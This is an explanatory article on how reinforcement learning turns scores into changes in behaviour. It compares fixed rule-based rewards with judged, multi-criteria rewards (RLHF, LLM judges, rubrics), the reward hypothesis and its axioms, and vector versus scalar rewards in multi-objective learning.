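# Learning from Simple Fixed Rewards and from Multi-Criteria Judgement in Reinforcement Learning

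## How reinforcement learning uses rules, judges and criteria

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, something scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, walking robots and the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

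Scores in reinforcement learning can come from a fixed rule or from judgement. A chess program can take its score from the result of the game, which is a win, draw or loss. An essay has no such result, so a person or another model has to judge whether it is accurate, clear and worth reading. Researchers disagree about how much this difference affects what a system can learn, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a learning algorithm does with a score.

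### From a score to a change in behaviour

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the basic vocabulary with a thermostat that observes the temperature of a room and turns a heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. This reward is scalar, meaning a single number. The thermostat's policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. At the start, the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, heating a cold room yields more reward than heating a warm one, so the policy shifts towards turning the heater on when the room is cold.

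Turning the heater on at 60°F earns nothing straight away, because the room takes time to warm. For this reason the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from a given moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 over four steps give a return of 0.81 + 0.73, or about 1.54.

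Language models are usually trained on a simpler version of the problem. The prompt is the situation, the whole answer counts as one action, and the model receives one score at the end. Lambert notes that engineers then normally set γ to 1, so the return equals the reward.

A neural network stores its policy in a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Policy-gradient methods change them in proportion to a product of two things:

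change in parameters ∝ (how good the action was) × ∇ log π(action | situation)

Here π is the probability the policy gave the action, and moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π makes that action more likely. A positive multiplier moves the parameters in that direction, a negative one moves them in the opposite direction, and the multiplier's size determines how far they move.

Expected reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its reward. Only the probabilities depend on the policy's parameters. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of expected reward is the average of reward × ∇ log π over answers the policy produces. An engineer can estimate this average by sampling, without differentiating the reward or knowing how it was produced. Because the reward enters only as a multiplier,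 the same algorithm can use scores from a game, a test suite, a crowdworker or another neural network.

Multiplying by the raw reward causes a problem, though. If a grader gives every essay between 6 and 9 out of 10, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled essay, including the worst. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, the expected score, and multiply by the difference, which is called the advantage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that subtracting a baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, provided the baseline does not depend on the chosen action, and that a well-chosen baseline makes the estimate of the update much less noisy.

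### One update in numbers

Methods differ mainly in how they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual choice for early chatbots, trains a second network to predict the return. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops that network and instead samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another.

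Suppose the prompt is an arithmetic problem and the policy writes four answers. A program compares each final number with the reference and returns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean reward is 0.5, so the differences from the mean are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The squared differences are 0.25 each and add up to 1. Dividing that sum by three (one fewer than the number of answers) gives 0.333, and the square root of this, 0.577, is the sample standard deviation. Dividing each difference by 0.577 gives an advantage of about +0.87 for each correct answer and −0.87 for each wrong one.

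GRPO assigns an answer's advantage to every token (a word or word fragment) in it. The update then makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely, by an amount that depends on the step size. Suppose a toy policy can give only these four answers, each with a probability of 25%. It keeps one adjustable number per answer, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of those numbers. Adding a tenth of each answer's advantage to its number moves the correct answers to about 27.2% each and the wrong ones to about 22.8%. In a real language model, all answers share the same parameters, so the update also affects similar answers that weren't sampled. GRPO limits the update in two ways. It stops rewarding further movement once a token's probability has shifted by a set proportion within a batch, and it penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference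 copy of the model.

The figure of 0.87 depends on a convention. Wang and colleagues write the formula with division by the full group size, which makes the standard deviation 0.5 and the advantages exactly +1 and −1. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training method, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate, along with group size and the diversity of the rewards. For a fixed group size it only rescales the step. The spread of the scores matters more, as other groups of four show (all with the sample version):

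| Scores of the four answers | Advantages |
| --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.87, +0.87, −0.87, −0.87 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.50, −0.50, −0.50, −0.50 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 | +1.13, +0.48, −0.48, −1.13 |
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 | about +0.87, +0.87, −0.87, −0.87 |

Training reinforces a success more strongly when it is the only one in its group than when successes are common. A group with identical scores provides no training signal, and some training recipes discard such prompts. The graded scores in the fourth row could come from a judge, and they go through the same calculation as a program's ones and zeros.

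The last row shows a problem, because a gap of one hundredth of a point produces almost the same update as the gap between right and wrong. A pass-or-fail program never returns scores a hundredth apart, but a judge can, and the difference may be noise. Lambert describes a related objection from Liu and colleagues, who proposed removing the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that the policy gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. However, removing it also weakens the signal from hard problems on which only one sample succeeds.

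### Where the score comes from

The simplest source of reward is a program that follows a fixed procedure, such as computing a game score, matching an output against a known answer, or running tests on computer code. This is called a rule-based reward. Whatever checks an output during training is called a verifier, so here the program is the verifier. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies this method to language models, on tasks whose answers can be checked against a reference or a test. Wang and colleagues describe how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with rewards for accuracy and correct formatting, and deliberately left out neural reward models to avoid reward hacking. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score without improving the quality that the score stands for. Rule-based rewards are limited because many worthwhile tasks have no answer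 key.

For those, the established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to one prompt and pick the better. Engineers then fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score and so predicts which one people would prefer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

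P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose the reward model scores two explanations of opportunity cost at 2.0 and 1.0. The formula predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. A gap of 3 would give 95%, and equal scores would give 50%. During fitting, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice people made. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if they chose the higher-scoring explanation and 1.31 if they chose the other. The fitting procedure adjusts the network to lower the average penalty. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, so each ranking supplied between 6 and 36 pairs for comparison.

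The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would predict the same 73%, so a reward model's output has no natural zero, whereas a 1 from an answer checker means "correct" on every prompt. Comparisons within a prompt also don't determine how scores on one prompt relate to scores on another. GRPO handles this well because it also compares answers only within a prompt, and *DeepSeekMath* presents this match as an advantage of the method.

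A bigger loss occurs before fitting starts, because the data record only the labeller's choice and not the reasons for it. A labeller may have preferred an explanation for its accuracy despite its clumsy style. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, counts this among the main drawbacks of RLHF, because developers lose control over individual criteria when preferences express them only in aggregate. The resulting score is a proxy reward, which training optimises in place of the quality it stands for. Lambert uses the term for reward models, but a test suite is also a proxy for working software, since it covers only the cases that somebody thought to test.

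A third source, the LLM judge, needs no fitting. It is a language model with instructions to grade outputs. It commonly reads two answers and picks the better one, but it can also grade a single answer, say from 1 to 5, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison. Lambert reproduces the instructions from MT-Bench, a test of chat ability. The judge is told to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and then to return a single verdict of A, B or a tie. This is a holistic judgement, meaning that the judge makes an overall assessment rather than working through the criteria one at a time.

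Such judges often agree well with people, but they have known biases. According to Wolfe, these include preferences for longer answers, for answers in a particular position in the prompt, and for the judge's own writing. Lambert adds that these judges tend to score lower than purpose-built reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

The remaining source is a judge that uses a rubric. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's outputs, each of which can be checked independently. They distinguish analytic rubrics, which score each dimension of quality separately, from atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that Wolfe describes, uses atomic rubrics. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation and gave every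 criterion a weight, and a language model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. A hypothetical rubric for an answer about sudden chest pain might give heavy weight to whether it tells the person to call an ambulance and less to whether it avoids jargon.

To train on a rubric, engineers have to combine the verdicts into a single reward, commonly by taking a weighted sum or asking the judge for an overall score. Wolfe points out that a rubric with only one criterion, checked by a program, is the same as RLVR.

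### Three differences inside one contrast

The contrast between "simple fixed rewards" and "subjective evaluation on many criteria" combines three distinctions: whether the reward covers one criterion or several, whether it comes from a rule or from judgement (a judged reward), and whether it stays fixed or changes during training. These differences often occur together, but any of them can vary without the others.

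In the main reasoning stage of training for DeepSeek's R1, the successor to R1-Zero, rules computed a reward for accuracy, format and language consistency, so the reward covered several criteria without any judgement. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments instead used a trained reward model to score answers, but it assessed only mathematical correctness, and its training labels came from a rule that checked final answers.

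Whether the reward signal changes during training is a separate matter. A reward model that engineers freeze before training starts is as constant as a chess rule, and gives the same answer to the same prompt the same score throughout. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic retrained its reward models about once a week on fresh human feedback in its early work on RLHF. *DeepSeekMath* also tried retraining, because an old reward model may no longer be able to supervise a policy that has changed. It updated the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, mixed in 10% of older data, and ran two rounds, with most of the gain in the first.

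Rule-based signals can move too. In Absolute Zero, a self-training method that Wang and colleagues review, one model both invents programming problems and solves them. The reward for inventing a problem is one minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver never succeeds. A problem that the solver cracks a quarter of the time earns 0.75. Once practice has raised the rate to 90%, the same problem earns 0.10. The formula has not changed and no one has exercised any judgement, but the signal has shifted under the policy. (Randomness is something else. A judge that gives 7 on one reading and 8 on the next is noisy, and may still be fixed on average.)

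Four familiar cases separate the differences:

| Example | Criteria | Source of the score | During training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A win at chess | One, the result | Rule | Fixed |
| A walking robot with programmed terms for speed, balance and energy use | Several | Rule | Fixed, unless engineers retune the terms |
| A single thumbs-up from a user | One overall verdict | Judgement | Can change as raters and their tastes change |
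| A medical answer graded on a rubric | Several | Judgement, item by item | Fixed while the rubric and the judge stay the same |

The usual contrast is between the chess win and the medical answer, which leaves out the two rows between them. This makes comparisons hard to interpret. If a model trained on answer matching improves faster than one trained on a judge's opinion of its essays, the cause could be the number of criteria, the unreliability of the judge, a shift in the signal, or the difference between the tasks.

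The number of criteria behind a reward depends on whether we count what the judge considers or what the algorithm receives. A user who gives a thumbs-up may have weighed tone, accuracy and length, but the algorithm receives only the single rating. Even the scores from a twenty-item rubric are usually combined into one number before GRPO computes an advantage.

Views on which of these differences matters for learning fall into four groups. The first is that a single reward number is enough, because a scalar can express any goal worth training for, however many qualities the goal involves. The second is that several criteria need a vector reward, with a separate number for each criterion, because a single total hides the trade-offs between them. The third is that reliable checking is what matters, and that training works wherever a verifier, whether a program or a model, can tell good outputs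 from bad. The fourth, held by those who build rubrics, is that judgement can be divided into checkable criteria, so the methods that worked for mathematics could extend to medicine, writing and other open-ended tasks.

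## The view that a single reward number is enough

The case for a single reward number begins with Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. In 2004, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal over time. If the hypothesis is true, writing a good essay and winning at chess are the same kind of problem for a learner, even though the essay is harder to score.

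*Reward is enough* (2021), which Sutton wrote with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, proposed more broadly that maximising reward can account for intelligence and the abilities that go with it. Lecture slides from McGill University (2022) show, one after the other, the 2004 hypothesis about what a goal is and the 2021 hypothesis about where abilities come from.

Silver and colleagues illustrate their claim with an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. The agent might have to learn to tell pebbles apart, understand how tides move them, use tools and persuade people to help. The reward is as simple as the result of a chess game, but the environment makes a variety of skills necessary.

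Silver and colleagues argue that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of several objectives. Suppose an essay scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity, and accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and clarity 0.3. The learner receives a reward of 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71. OpenAI built the reward for its program that plays Dota 2, a team video game, by adding up several signals from the game, with weights that partly reflected the designers' opinions of what mattered. Silver and colleagues regard multi-objective learning and learning with a human in the loop as special cases of maximising reward, so a solution to the general problem would also cover them.

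Sutton meant something weaker than the paper's title suggests. In AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021), Stephen Hanson suggested that the paper should have explained how agents build models of the world. Sutton replied that reward is "enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". On this reading, a reward defines success, but researchers still have to find an algorithm that achieves it. Sutton and Barto are more cautious about the problem itself in the slides for their book *Reinforcement Learning*. They ask whether a scalar is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

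### When preferences fit into one number

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a scalar reward can express. They define a goal without numbers, as a ranking of histories, where a history is the sequence of observations and actions an agent goes through. Because chance affects most outcomes, the ranking must also cover gambles, such as a 70% chance of one history and a 30% chance of another. The ranking can belong to a designer who watches and rewards the agent, so the framework also fits a labeller who reads a chatbot's answers. Bowling and colleagues then set five conditions, or axioms, that the ranking must satisfy.

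Completeness means that, for every pair of gambles, a judge either prefers one or likes both equally, as someone may like an apple and a banana. A judge who has no view on how two options compare violates completeness, as people may when they try to weigh justice against mercy, or an accurate report against a moving poem.

Transitivity rules out cycles. If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A must be at least as good as C. A judge with several criteria can break this rule without noticing. Suppose she prefers whichever of two essays wins on more criteria, and ranks three essays like this:

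| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Originality | C | A | B |

Suppose a judge compares outputs in pairs on accuracy, clarity and originality, and prefers the one that wins on at least two. A beats B on accuracy and originality, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and originality. Giving each output a single score cannot reproduce these verdicts, because A would need to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

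Independence concerns gambles that share an outcome. Take a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and another with the same weighting that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin. Goals that set a limit on an average can violate this. Imagine a taxi firm that wants the fastest service whose average safety margin is not below zero:

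| Driving style | Speed | Safety margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 5 | 0 |
| Aggressive | 9 | −1 |
| Slow | 2 | +1 |

The firm picks steady driving over aggressive driving because aggressive driving breaks the limit. If the firm mixes each half and half with slow driving, the steady mixture averages a speed of 3.5 and a margin of 0.5, and the aggressive mixture averages 5.5 and 0. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the firm prefers the aggressive one, which is faster. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such constraints can violate independence, and another to show that they can violate continuity.

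Continuity requires a break-even point between better and worse outcomes. Suppose a judge ranks a correct, well-written medical answer above a correct but clumsy one, and ranks both above a fatally wrong one. She must then consider some gamble between the well-written answer and the fatal one exactly as good as the clumsy answer for certain. The chance of the fatal answer may be tiny, but if she would refuse every such gamble, however small the risk, she violates the axiom. Bowling and colleagues note that Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 to extend the theory to utilities with several dimensions.

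These four axioms come from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function, which gives each history a single number, such that the preferred gamble is always the one with the higher average utility. The break-even gamble shows how to find this number. We can set the utility of the fatal answer to 0 and that of the well-written answer to 1. If the judge is indifferent between the clumsy answer and a gamble with a 98% chance of the well-written answer and a 2% chance of the fatal one, the clumsy answer has a utility of 0.98. The learner needs only this number, though the judge may have considered accuracy, tone and the risk of harm in choosing it.

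### The condition about time

A utility applies to a complete history, while a robot or a game-playing program usually receives rewards step by step. An engineer could define the reward for each step as the resulting change in utility, but calculating that change may require remembering everything that came before. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which allows each reward to depend only on its own step.

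Suppose the same step t comes before either of two histories, A and B. The axiom requires the preference for t-then-A over t-then-B to be γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. An earlier step can therefore weaken a preference between two futures but can't reverse it. When γ(t) is 1, the preference stays equally strong. In that case, someone with an even chance of a good evening or a dull one should not care which of them a ten-minute wait would come before.

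Essays can easily violate this axiom if each paragraph is rewarded separately. A closing paragraph with a good anecdote may be better than one without it, unless the opening has already told the same anecdote. In that case the ranking of the two closings reverses, and no γ between 0 and 1 can reverse a ranking. Scoring the complete essay avoids the problem because the judge sees both paragraphs. When the whole answer counts as one action, as it usually does for language models, the first four axioms are enough.

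The theorem of Bowling and colleagues is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ for which average utility ranks every gamble correctly, where

utility of a history = r(first step) + γ(first step) × utility of the remaining steps

The empty history has utility 0. For three steps, the formula gives r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃. This is the return from the thermostat example, except that the discount may vary from step to step. The preferences determine the reward up to a positive scale factor, so doubling every reward leaves the goal unchanged.

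The axioms do not limit how many qualities a preference can depend on. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use. They accept that rewards with several dimensions can express more goals than a scalar can, but point out that the additional goals violate at least one axiom. A taxi company that can rank every gamble consistently can therefore use a scalar reward, however complicated the reasons for its rankings.

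The utility of a finished essay can be any function of its qualities, which is more general than the weighted sums in *Reward is enough*. For example, a judge may give zero to every inaccurate essay and score the rest on style. She still satisfies the first four axioms if she ranks gambles by their average score.

The dispute is then whether the axioms are reasonable demands on a goal. Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, reject the hypothesis because some tasks, including risk-averse ones, cannot be expressed with a scalar reward at each step. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call the hypothesis one of the field's dogmas, although Abel also co-authored the theorem.

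### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Six years before the theorem, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that human judgement could replace a programmed reward in practice. The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. A reward model learned to predict these choices by adding up its predicted rewards over each clip and applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the totals. Meanwhile, the policy trained on the predicted rewards, and its latest behaviour supplied new clips to compare. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

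In the best-known result, 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. Christiano and colleagues thought it unclear how anyone would program a reward for a backflip. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons, and about 1,300 taught an agent in the racing game Enduro to stay level with other cars for much of the time. The researchers supplied the feedback for these behaviours themselves. They had no programmed score to check the results against, so the evidence consists of videos.

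Christiano and colleagues tested their method on tasks that already had a programmed reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to assess the finished policy. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the programmed reward, although their training was less stable. The researchers then replaced the person with a program that always chose the clip with the higher programmed reward. Agents trained on 1,400 of the program's comparisons did slightly better than agents that received the programmed reward directly. The researchers suggest that the reward model gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward, so the agent had more to learn from along the way.

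Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, for which people made 5,500 comparisons per game:

| Game | Performance against an agent trained on the game's reward |
| --- | --- |
| BeamRider and Pong | Matched or came close with 3,300 synthetic comparisons |
| Seaquest | Came close with synthetic comparisons, but learned more slowly |
| Qbert | Came close with synthetic comparisons, but never passed the first level with human ones |
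| Space Invaders and Breakout | Improved substantially with synthetic comparisons, but never caught up |
| Enduro | Did better with human comparisons |

On most games, human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. Each result with human feedback came from a single training run, so small differences between games may be due to chance.

These experiments favour the single-number view because, once the reward model produced scores, Christiano and colleagues were "left with a traditional reinforcement learning problem". They used existing algorithms with settings that already worked for programmed rewards, and adjusted only the setting that encourages the robotics agents to explore, because the reward model kept changing during training. A rule-based reward that changed during training could require the same adjustment.

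However, the experiments are weaker evidence about essays or medical advice. Contractors worked from a task description of one or two sentences, and it is much easier to see whether a robot has landed on its foot than whether a medical answer is safe.

### From a reward that exists to one that works

The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists for any goal that satisfies the axioms, but someone still has to find it. Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm that sorts outcomes by preference and then searches for break-even gambles between the best and the worst. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps, so it is practical for a small game. It is infeasible for text because, if each answer counts as one step, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token answers.

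Writing the reward by hand is also difficult. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles eggs, whose reward would have to be computed from its sensor readings. Silver and Sutton have since proposed making the reward adjustable. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), their agent would respond to a user's feedback by adding measures to its reward function and removing those that no longer matter. A blog post, *Experience Is More Than Reward*, objects that the proposal doesn't explain which signal should take priority when two conflict. This objection is serious for judged tasks because an essay judge's work is mostly resolving such conflicts.

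A reward model avoids both problems by generalising from a limited number of comparisons to behaviour that nobody has ranked, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will generalise correctly. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and its rallies went on indefinitely.

The theorem also doesn't ensure that judges report their preferences accurately. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people's choices often depart from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues respond that expressing a goal is distinct from behaving rationally in pursuit of it. This answers the objection to the theorem, but a reward model has to learn from the choices people actually make. In the 2017 robotics experiments by Christiano and colleagues, human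 feedback ranged from half as efficient as synthetic feedback to equally efficient, depending on the task. The researchers assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time. They also let labellers mark two clips as impossible to compare, and excluded those pairs from the data. Such a response violates the completeness axiom, but the reward model still gives both clips a score.

Finally, an accurate reward may be too hard to learn from. An Enduro agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so the game's own reward gives it little guidance. The human labellers tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their judgements scored higher in the game than the agent trained on the game's score. The best reward for training an agent can therefore differ from the reward that defines its goal. Similarly, when every answer in a GRPO group fails, a judge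 who gives partial credit can restore the training signal, as long as the credit goes to answers that are closer to succeeding.

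## The view that several criteria need more than one fixed number

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), who study learning with several objectives, replied directly to *Reward is enough* in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accept that a scalar reward can account for some abilities, such as imitation, but consider it a poor basis for behaviour that has to balance conflicting aims. They favour a vector reward, which would give the learner both of the earlier essay's scores, 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity, instead of the total of 0.71.

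The pair of scores contains more information than the total. With the same weights, an essay that scores 0.59 for accuracy and 0.99 for clarity also totals 0.71, so a learner that receives only totals can't tell an accurate but awkward essay from a clear but inaccurate one.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that, after they gave a talk in 2015, Sutton said that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". The two sides are closer than this suggests, because an agent with a vector reward must also choose a single action. It does so with a utility function, which turns the separate numbers into one measure of what the user wants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer combines the criteria before the agent receives the reward, whereas an agent with a vector reward combines them itself after learning how its actions affect each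 one. The two sides disagree about what is lost when the designer combines the criteria in advance.

One drawback of combining several criteria into a single fixed reward is lost flexibility. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a self-driving car trained on a single reward for travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If fuel becomes much more expensive, engineers have to redefine the reward and train the car again. A car that had learned about each factor separately could prepare policies for different preferences in advance, then switch immediately to a more economical one. In the preprint of the paper, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) build this into a cycle of review and adjustment. The system computes a set of policies for different utility functions, selects one and runs it. An overseer then reviews the outcome and can change the utility function without retraining the system.

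Vamplew and colleagues also worry about safety. They compare Silver and colleagues' pebble-collecting agent to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They recommend adding rewards for aims such as safety and obeying the law.

However, a designer who forgets about safety will leave it out of a vector as easily as out of a sum. Separate numbers are more useful when the designer has included an objective but scores on it fall during training. Suppose an assistant's helpfulness rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while its harmlessness falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The average rises from 0.7 to 0.8, so training appears to be going well. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a common problem, in which a combined reward favours whichever aims are easiest to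 improve. Engineers could notice the fall in harmlessness by recording each score separately, even if they train on the average. The problem is therefore a strong argument for recording each criterion separately, but a weaker one for giving the learner a vector.

Most of the case for vector rewards rests on argument rather than experiments. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley mention their own work on avoiding side effects, in which a single-objective agent was sometimes much harder to tune to behave safely than a multi-objective one. They acknowledge that learning from vectors usually needs more computation, and that the extra computation grows with the number of objectives.

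### The Pareto front and a policy that no weights select

Before choosing weights, it helps to know which trade-offs are available. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other available policy does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of all Pareto-optimal policies. *VC-Soup* (2026) applies the idea to language models and measures a model's performance on each value by its average reward across prompts.

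Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise test results for patients, and grades each summary on accuracy and readability. It can choose from three policies, each of which always gets the same scores:

| Policy | Accuracy | Readability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precise | 1 | 0 |
| Simple | 0 | 1 |
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each policy beats each of the others on at least one criterion, so all three are Pareto optimal. If the hospital gives accuracy a weight of w and readability a weight of 1 − w, the precise policy scores w, the simple policy scores 1 − w, and the balanced policy scores 0.4. Since w and 1 − w add to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so the balanced policy never has the highest score. Changing the weights can only switch the hospital between the precise policy's unreadable summaries and the simple policy's inaccurate ones.

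On a graph of accuracy against readability, the balanced policy lies below the straight line between the other two, in what researchers call a concave region of the Pareto front. Vamplew and colleagues object to weighted sums because no set of weights favours the policies in such regions. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) raises the same problem for language models that use tools.

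The hospital could also toss a coin for each patient to choose between the precise and the simple policy. Over many patients, this averages 0.5 on both criteria, which is better than the balanced policy's 0.4. If only averages matter, the balanced policy is no longer Pareto optimal, and rejecting it based on the weighted sum was correct. But with the coin toss, every patient gets a summary that is either unreadable or wrong.

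### Scoring averages and averaging scores

Suppose the hospital decides that a summary is only as good as its weaker criterion. It could average accuracy and readability over all patients and then take the lower average. Researchers call this the scalarised expected return. Alternatively, it could take the lower score for each patient and then average those, which gives the expected scalarised return. If f is the function that combines the criteria,

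scalarised expected return = f(average scores)

expected scalarised return = average of f(scores)

The two calculations lead to different choices:

| Policy | Lower of the two averages | Average of each patient's lower score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precise | 0 | 0 |
| Simple | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0 |

The coin toss wins if the hospital averages the outcomes on each criterion and then scores those averages, but the balanced policy wins if the hospital scores each outcome first and then averages the scores. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that the order makes no difference for a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages.

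The effect can also occur with scoring rules other than taking the lower score. *AETDICE* (2026) includes an example with the same structure that scores two returns by the logarithm of their product. Returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) would produce its figures. A weighted sum selects one of the extremes, which scores log 9. Scoring the average returns selects an even mixture of the extremes, which scores log 25. Averaging the scores selects the middle action, which scores log 16.

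The right calculation depends on whether a good result in one episode can make up for a bad one in another. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) recommends averaging the scores for critical decisions such as cancer detection, and scoring the averages for repeated ones such as investments. An investor can offset one year's loss with the next year's gain, but an accurate summary for one patient doesn't help another whose summary is inaccurate. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) points out that a patient gets only one episode of treatment. It gives an example of a policy that averages 50% more than another on both objectives, yet has a combined score of zero in every episode.

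If the hospital cares about each patient, it doesn't need a vector reward. It can wait until a summary is finished and use the lower of its two scores as an ordinary scalar reward. Suppose GRPO samples four summaries: two precise, one simple and one balanced. With the lower score as the reward, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.4, and the balanced summary gets an advantage of +1.5. With an equally weighted sum, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and the balanced summary gets an advantage of −1.5. Both rewards are scalars and differ only in how they combine the two scores.

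### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Waiting until the end is less convenient for a robot or a game-playing program. Its step-by-step reward is normally Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current situation and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such a reward can express. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of situations and actions). They proved that each definition includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

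In one of their examples, an agent with two actions must use each of them in exactly one of two situations. A robot waiter, for instance, might visit table 1 and then table 2, and have to serve fish at one and meat at the other, in either order. A Markov reward gives each possible serving a number, F1 or M1 for fish or meat at table 1, and F2 or M2 at table 2. The acceptable policies earn F1 + M2 and M1 + F2. The unacceptable policies, which serve the same dish twice, earn F1 + F2 and M1 + M2. Each pair of totals adds up to F1 + M1 + F2 + M2, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer chooses.

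The difficulty disappears if the reward at table 2 can depend on what the robot served at table 1. Abel and colleagues left out rewards that depend on history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that learning may be impractical.

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. They tested 200 sets for each combination of settings, and for nearly every combination, some sets had no suitable reward. Sets of very different policies were harder to express than sets of similar ones, although they warn that this pattern may not hold in other environments. They also provide an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists.

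*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) sets a stricter test, in which a reward must rank every policy correctly. A reward that only makes the best policy optimal is much easier to find. But training in a complex environment seldom reaches the best policy, so the reward also has to distinguish between imperfect policies.

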